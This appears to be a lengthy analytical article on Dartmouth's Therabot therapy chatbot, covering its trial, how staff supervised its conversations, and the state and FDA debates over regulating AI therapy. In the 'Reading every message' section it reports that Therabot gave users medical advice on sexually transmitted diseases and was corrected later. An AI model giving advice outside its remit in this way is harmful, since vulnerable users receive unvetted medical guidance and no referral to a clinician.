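About 95 percent of the Therabot group used the app. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, they sent an average of 260 messages and spent 6.18 hours on it, which Dartmouth equates to about eight therapy sessions. Individuals sent between one and 1,557 messages. People wrote about divorce, unemployment and trouble at work as well as their symptoms, often in the middle of the night.

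Jacobson had expected the drop in symptoms, but the bond that people formed with Therabot surprised him. The researchers measured this bond with the questionnaire that patients fill in about human therapists. It assesses working alliance, the trust and agreement on goals between a patient and a therapist. The average score of 3.59 was close to the usual score in outpatient therapy. Some users called Therabot "Thera," and some opened the app just to check in on it.

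Therapists value a strong alliance because it tends to accompany better results. But similar scores do not mean that people felt the same way about the chatbot as they would about a person, since nobody in the trial rated both. When the researchers asked directly how similar Therabot was to a real therapist, the average answer was 4.90 out of 7.

A bond with a program that is always available also has risks. Heinz told Valley News that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended. Dominic Candido, a psychologist uninvolved in the project, told the same paper that round-the-clock access could make people dependent. He takes emergency calls from his own patients but deliberately isn't available whenever they have a question. Jacobson told What's Your Problem? that the attachment would give him pause if Therabot weren't delivering evidence-based treatment. That addresses only part of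 the worry, because people can depend on a good treatment too.

### Reading every message

The team read every message in the trial. During the first half, Jacobson also monitored them all himself, usually within an hour, and got little sleep. His worst fear was that Therabot would contribute to a suicide.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. One problem the team had not foreseen was that several users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease in detail and asked how to treat it. Therabot gave them medical advice when it should have sent them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was mostly reasonable, but the team contacted each of these users to recommend seeing a physician. The underlying models had presumably learned about such diseases from general text, and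 two years of safety work on mental health had not stopped Therabot from using that knowledge.

The team made 13 corrections, a small number compared with the roughly 26,000 messages that users sent. This counts only the replies bad enough for the team to contact someone, so it leaves out other poor replies. Staff saw replies only after Therabot had sent them, so they could correct a harmful one but not keep it from reaching the user.

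A trial of this size also cannot rule out rare but serious harms. Even if none of 106 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be almost 3 percent, or nearly 30,000 in every million users. Jacobson and Heinz both said after the trial that Therabot was not ready to operate without supervision.

One Depresh Mode listener asked what a chatbot solves if clinicians have to watch over it. Jacobson replied that the team would reduce supervision as evidence of safety built up. Software would flag the messages that a person should see, and staff would no longer read the rest. That would save a lot of labor, but it would also change the treatment tested in the trial. Users in the trial knew that staff were reading their messages and sometimes heard from them, which may account for some of the benefit.

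### Compared with what?

Jacobson has said that Therabot's results are comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy, and that he thinks it is already no worse than a human therapist. The trial did not test either claim. He was comparing the trial's effect sizes with those from other studies, which had different patients and often different comparison groups, and effect sizes depend on both.

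On What's Your Problem?, Jacobson said he hadn't compared Therabot directly with therapists because a first trial should establish how well a treatment works compared with no treatment. Most of the people he hopes to reach have no therapist, so their alternative to Therabot is no treatment. He planned to compare Therabot with therapists next.

This is a sensible order for the trials, but many people without a therapist have access to ChatGPT. Heinz told Valley News that there is "a big difference" between using Therabot and using ChatGPT for mental health symptoms. Comparing Therabot with a waitlist cannot show whether that difference affects how much people improve.

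Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made this kind of comparison with another product, ChatMind. They assigned 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind's structured therapy sessions, to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, or to no treatment. Compared with no treatment, ChatMind reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 with an effect size of 0.47 and ChatGPT with an effect size of 0.44. The difference between the two chatbots was close to zero. Without the ChatGPT group, the trial would have looked like a modest success for a specially designed therapy chatbot.

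Therabot may still be better than ChatGPT. ChatMind was a general model given instructions, without training dialogues like Therabot's, and the participants were not seeking treatment. With 44 people in one chatbot group and 60 in the other, the trial could also have missed a real difference of up to about 0.4. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or on a second measure of depression. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute Therabot's advantage over a waitlist to its special training until someone runs the same comparison with Therabot. The stronger reason for that training may turn out to be safety. Jacobson says his team tested general models during development and found that they often behaved dangerously.

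Participants also rated their own symptoms and, as in the Tessa trial, knew which group they were in. People who have spent six hours with an app they like may feel obliged to report improvement. The questionnaires are standard, and trials of human therapy have the same weakness. Assessment by an interviewer who did not know which group each person was in would have been a useful check.

Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the improvement lasts, which matters because depression often returns. The participants were probably more open to AI than most patients, since they had answered an advertisement for a chatbot study, and about 60 percent had a college degree. Jacobson calls the trial a decent size for a first attempt but not convincing enough to justify a release, and wants a larger one.

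The people who built Therabot also ran the trial, with funding from Dartmouth. This is common for a new treatment, and random assignment kept them from picking the patients most likely to improve for the Therabot group. But they still influenced what to measure and how to analyze it. According to the registry record, the team will not share individual participants' data, so other researchers can't rerun the analysis. They would have to test Therabot themselves, which would require the team's permission.

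## Public role, new projects and disputes since the trial

Since the trial came out in March 2025, Jacobson and Heinz have often spoken to legislators, regulators and reporters about AI therapy, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*. In a Union Leader article excerpted by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, Jacobson and Marsch argued that because many people already use AI for their mental health, the task now is to develop, test and release it safely.

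### Which chatbots he considers safe

Jacobson wants developers to build therapy chatbots specifically for therapy, using training examples that experts have checked against proven treatments. He also wants them to test the chatbots in controlled studies and have clinicians monitor them once people use them. Therabot fits this description, although its only controlled trial so far compared it with a waitlist.

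He contrasts this with companies that take a general model and, without otherwise changing it, tell it to act like a therapist through a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user normally doesn't see. On What's Your Problem?, he said that such products always look polished, which makes their dangers harder to spot, and that he suspected many were really dangerous. He reworked Silicon Valley's motto as "move fast and break people."

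In that April 2025 interview, Jacobson also said that the companies had no evidence that their products worked. There is now evidence for at least one such product. In the 2026 trial, ChatMind, the general model with therapy instructions, reduced depression scores compared with no treatment. But Jacobson's objections to these products are mostly about safety, and a fall in average scores is weak evidence of how a chatbot treats the rare user in danger.

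He advises people who already use general chatbots for therapy to be as careful as they would be with the internet. He says they may benefit, but should consider whether a change in behavior is safe before making it on a chatbot's advice. This is sensible for most people, but it offers less protection to someone with an eating disorder, who may believe that eating less is safe.

### Before the FDA

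In August 2025, Jacobson told Axios that reining in untested AI therapy would require "some new oversight institution," according to Geisel News' *Tech Firms, States Look to Rein in AI Chatbots' Mental Health Advice* (2025). On November 6, he addressed the existing regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose Digital Health Advisory Committee was discussing generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but no generative ones for mental health, according to the minutes, FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

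Jacobson urged the FDA not to regulate chatbots one disorder at a time, because most patients have more than one and their problems worsen each other. He also warned that models improve within months, so a product could be obsolete by the time the agency approved it. He wanted the agency to review the developer's organization and methods instead. When a committee member asked who would check whether a model's behavior had drifted, he said developers should test continually and the FDA should audit their testing process.

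That would suit software that changes often, but it would leave developers to look for failures in their own software. Other speakers wanted outsiders to do more of the testing. Two researchers from MIT proposed that companies let independent researchers, clinicians and patients test the models, for instance with simulated crises.

Jacobson argued that FDA oversight suffers from what he called a streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Oversight depends heavily on what a company claims its product is for. A company that says its chatbot treats depression invites scrutiny, while one that sells a general chatbot can avoid it even if millions of people use the chatbot for therapy. Strict rules for companies that claim to offer treatment could therefore reward general chatbot companies for making no claims and gathering no evidence.

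To show how large the unregulated market is, Jacobson told the committee that about half of "clinical populations" in a recent survey had used language models for mental health. He also said that one person in three has a disorder in a given year, in which case half of them would be about 17 percent of the population. In a University of New Hampshire survey from May 2026, reported by Valley News, only 4 percent of residents said they used AI for therapy or companionship. The surveys asked different people different questions, and some people may not want to admit to such use. Still, half is probably too high an estimate for everyone with a disorder. The streetlight argument depends only on there being many users, and 4 percent of American adults would be around ten million people.

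He also opposed making therapy chatbots available only by prescription, which he said would "preserve the status quo," according to the FDA transcript. Patients would first have to see a clinician, and the chatbots are being built because there are too few clinicians.

The committee was more cautious, and its members hesitated to support even a prescription chatbot for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, said that if he prescribed one, he would want regular reports on how the patient was doing. Members saw much greater risk in selling one over the counter and wanted strong evidence of long-term safety for any such product.

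Jacobson and the committee both want human oversight, but by different people. In Therabot's trial, the developer's staff monitored the conversations, and one such team can cover many users. Goodman wanted information to go to the patient's own clinician, who knows the patient but can oversee far fewer people.

The committee also asked for comparisons stronger than a waitlist, the only comparison in Therabot's trial. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association went further and told the meeting that no high-quality evidence shows generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson had just presented a randomized trial, so her statement holds only if "high-quality" excludes trials that rely on a waitlist and on patients' own ratings. In a New York Times article quoted in Geisel News' *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?*, he described the same evidence as "strong," which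 is fair only for the comparison with a waitlist.

### Two state bills

Jacobson testified against New Hampshire's Senate Bill 640 in January 2026, according to Citizens Count's *Should NH restrict the use of AI in mental health practice?* The bill would have applied licensing rules to AI therapy, and its sponsor, Republican senator Howard Pearl, wanted only licensed professionals to offer mental health treatment. Jacobson said the bill's review requirements would "turn scalable care back into unscalable care." He also said it would penalize clinicians and developers who used tested tools responsibly but would not stop teenagers from downloading open-source models.

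By February 20 he had also published an op-ed on the bill, according to Geisel News' *Lawmakers Target Mental Health Chatbots* (2026). He told the news service Pluribus that designers needed to reduce the risks of these systems, but that "there is a lot of promise here."

Jacobson insists on clinical oversight but opposes a bill requiring it because he disagrees with how much oversight it would require, and when. A chatbot saves professionals little time if they have to review everything, so he would leave most of the screening to software. But his approach depends on the software catching the dangerous messages, and the Therabot trial could not fully test that because staff were reading everything.

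The Senate passed a softer version on March 12. It barred AI from conducting "therapeutic communication" with a client unless a licensed professional was involved, but let professionals use tools that the FDA had authorized or that complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as long as they took due care. The FDA had not authorized any generative mental health device as of the November meeting, so a chatbot like Therabot would have had to qualify through HIPAA.

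The New Hampshire Psychological Association still objected to the bill. In a letter to a House committee, NHPA (2026) pointed out that HIPAA protects patients' data but does not make a chatbot safe in a crisis. It added that the bill would not cover ChatGPT or Character.AI, and that developers should be responsible for what their chatbots write because clinicians can't control the technology. Jacobson had similarly told the FDA committee that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm, though he said misuse by others complicates this.

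Deborah Warner, who asked New Hampshire legislators to hold SB 640 for further study, said a similar law in Illinois had forced Dartmouth researchers to end a collaboration with the University of Chicago on AI tools for mental health. Jacobson had criticized the Illinois law to the FDA as an all-out ban. The law does bar AI from communicating therapeutically with clients, but it lets clinicians use AI for notes, scheduling and billing. New Hampshire has not passed SB 640. Legislators could not get the interested groups to agree, so they sent it to a study committee.

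Neighboring Vermont did enact a law in June 2026, H.816, which requires a licensed professional to review AI-generated mental health advice before a patient sees it. Bassett reported for Seven Days that the bill cleared both chambers on voice votes without opposition. VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026) reported that the bill treated the use of AI in therapeutic decisions as unprofessional conduct and let the attorney general enforce this under consumer protection law. Therapists could still use AI to schedule, bill and transcribe sessions.

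Even the closely watched Therabot trial would not have met the Vermont standard, because staff read the chatbot's replies after users had received them. Reviewing each reply first would have prevented the medical advice that staff later had to correct, but users writing at night would have had to wait for a reply until staff were awake.

Supporters of the law describe its target differently. Lynn Currier, who directs the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, told VTDigger that the main aim was to keep independent therapy bots out of the state. The sponsor, Representative Daisy Berbeco, told Valley News that the law was "not to regulate companies." If Berbeco is right, Jacobson's objection to the New Hampshire bill also applies to Vermont's law, because clinicians who use a tested tool would face more risk than the company behind an untested one.

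Heinz doubts that Therabot will ever get federal approval, which could in principle settle some of this. He told Valley News that the FDA is used to drugs and apps that stay the same, while tools like Therabot keep changing. The FDA does have a procedure for reviewing a developer's planned changes in advance, but it works better for scheduled updates than for replies nobody can list beforehand. Heinz's doubt helps explain why Jacobson wants the agency to review developers.

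### Evergreen

Jacobson has long wanted to combine his research on chatbots with his research on sensor data. He said on *What's Your Problem?* that a therapist usually knows only what a patient reports, but a chatbot with sensor data could detect that someone had slept badly and had not left home all week. It could then bring this up before the pattern became entrenched.

Evergreen, a wellbeing app for Dartmouth students, is his first large attempt at this. Dartmouth announced the project in October 2025, while the team was still building the app. Marsch leads the project and Jacobson is its technical lead, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Campbell is another of its leaders. Students choose what data to share, such as their schedules, phone habits and heart rate. If a student wants help with anxiety, the app might show them that their heart rate is rising and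 suggest a breathing exercise. It can also message students without being prompted and base later suggestions on what has helped them before.

In Dartmouth's *Announcing Evergreen, an AI Tool for Student Well-Being*, Jacobson said the aim was to provide support "before struggles become clinical problems." That requires the app to recognize trouble early, which the lab has only partly managed to do in its sensor research. A mistimed suggestion to take a walk does little harm, so errors matter less in Evergreen than in a system that warns of a relapse, but students may still turn the app off if it is often wrong.

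The project will cost $16.5 million, according to The Dartmouth's *Parent and alumni donations have raised $5 million for Evergreen.AI*. Of this, $7.5 million is for the first two years and $9 million for finishing the app and taking it to other campuses. All the money comes from donors, mostly alumni and parents. About 60 percent of the first $5 million pays for more than 130 positions for undergraduates, who write content and teach the chatbot about life at Dartmouth.

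The version planned for testing in 2026 uses a chatbot with prewritten replies, like Tessa, and is less advanced than the publicity suggests. The team planned to try it with 10 to 15 students and then run a randomized trial with 198. After that, it would test a generative version with 600, in trials Dartmouth scheduled for 2027. This order is cautious, but good results from the first trial would not show that the generative chatbot is safe or useful. The center has not posted results from either phase.

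The first trial may also be too small. Most students are not ill, so they have less room to improve than patients, and Tessa's effect size in a prevention trial was only about 0.2. If Evergreen's effect is the same size and the team divides the 198 students evenly, the trial has only about a 30 percent chance of detecting it, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence that Evergreen doesn't work. With 600 students, the chance of detecting the effect would be about 70 percent.

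Students also have reason to worry about privacy, because the app could hold a record of their sleep, movements and low moods on the campus where they live, study and are graded. Jacobson has acknowledged that a breach of such data could do great harm. In response, the team lets students decide on each type of data separately, encrypts what it collects and stores it on servers bought for the purpose. Marsch told The Dartmouth that no outside company would handle the data and that the College would not have access to it.

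These are substantial protections against companies and administrators. Dartmouth also promises that no one outside the development team can access the data, but more than 250 undergraduates have helped shape the app, so users would want to know that their classmates cannot read their conversations. Under the plan to spread Evergreen to other campuses, each campus would need to provide the same safeguards. Marsch said there were no plans to commercialize it.

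### Therabot Labs and the missing comparison

Therabot is still not available to the public. A tool that analyzes chat logs for relationship problems and a subscription wellness app both use the name, but neither is related to it. Heinz told Valley News in August 2026 that he couldn't say when, or whether, Dartmouth's Therabot would reach the market.

Dartmouth reported in July that Therabot was in beta testing and that several trials in different clinical settings were either finishing or about to start, but it did not name the trials. In April 2025, Jacobson had said that the next trial would compare Therabot with human therapists and that his team had applied for funding. By early December 2026, the team had announced neither the start of this trial nor results from the larger trial that Jacobson wanted before any release.

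During the April 2025 interview, the host remarked that Jacobson was not making a company and had no money at stake. Jacobson did not dispute this, but later said he was considering both nonprofit and for-profit ways to release Therabot. He said he would choose a for-profit structure to reach more people, not to make money for himself, and that the project would need some revenue to keep the servers running and pay for supervision. The next month, Dawn reported that the team was considering a nonprofit and that Heinz thought a rush for profit would compromise safety.

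By July 2026, Jacobson and Heinz had founded Therabot Labs, LLC, to bring the chatbot into use. An LLC can pay profits to its owners. Dartmouth's announcement does not give the owners' shares or the company's founding date, so it is unclear whether the company existed when Jacobson spoke to the FDA or testified in New Hampshire.

The two men's statements about Therabot now warrant the same caution as any founders' statements about their product. That includes their statements on policy, because a rule favoring chatbots with expert-written training data, a controlled trial and human oversight would give Therabot an advantage over most of its competitors. The rule may still be a good one, and Jacobson was already criticizing competitors in April 2025, when he was undecided about starting a company. The trial data also predate Dartmouth's announcement of the company. Future trials are a greater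 concern because the founders could gain from a good result. An independent team should run at least one of them, preferably the comparison with therapists.

According to the same July announcement, Jacobson was also one of two finalists for the Chen Institute and Science Prize for AI Accelerated Research, an international award for early-career scientists. Sergey Stavisky, of the University of California, Davis, won. As a finalist, Jacobson received funding and published an essay in Science on July 16. In it, according to Geisel News, he wrote that Therabot "could lead to a regime change in the field."

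The prize honored the 2025 trial, so it adds no evidence that Therabot works. In the announcement, Jacobson said that "there is no replacement for in-person care" but that there are far too few providers. This was more modest than his statement a year earlier that he already thought Therabot was no worse than a therapist. The two statements are compatible if he means that a chatbot can match a therapist's average results without suiting every patient, but only the missing trial comparing the two could show whether it does.

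### A psychologist's objections

Dominic Candido, who has practiced for 35 years and once taught at Geisel, told Valley News that training Therabot on clinical material and basing it on CBT was "terrific." But he also has objections that apply to any chatbot, the first being that constant access can make people dependent.

Heinz accepts that users may become attached, but says that dependence also comes up in ordinary therapy. His team does not train Therabot to maximize the time people spend with it, and plans a formal handoff at the end of each study. Jacobson told the FDA committee that a good system should direct the bond toward treatment and away from companionship. These are reasonable precautions, but a handoff works because a study has an end date. A commercial service might not have one, and a company that charges by subscription would earn more from users who never left.

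Candido also says that a chatbot responds only to typed words. He watches how patients behave and teaches trainees to listen for what a patient is thinking as well as what they say. He uses this to work out who the patient is before choosing a treatment, which matters most when someone has several disorders at once. Jacobson's sensors could supply some of the missing information, such as whether a patient had stayed home all week, but they would not show that the patient had looked away when asked about their marriage. But some people may type things that they would hide from a person in the room. A trial comparing chatbots with therapists would help show whether the loss outweighs the gain.

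The hardest objection to answer is that an app lacks a therapist's duty to act in the patient's best interests. Jacobson compared chatbots to self-driving cars, arguing that people should judge them against human drivers rather than perfection. He also told the FDA committee that developers should be accountable for direct harm. That accountability covers what happens after something goes wrong, whereas the duty Candido describes applies throughout treatment, including when a patient is slowly getting worse and nobody has made an obvious mistake. Clinicians at Therabot Labs could take on that duty, but they would need to know users well enough to carry it out, which would limit how many people the service could treat.
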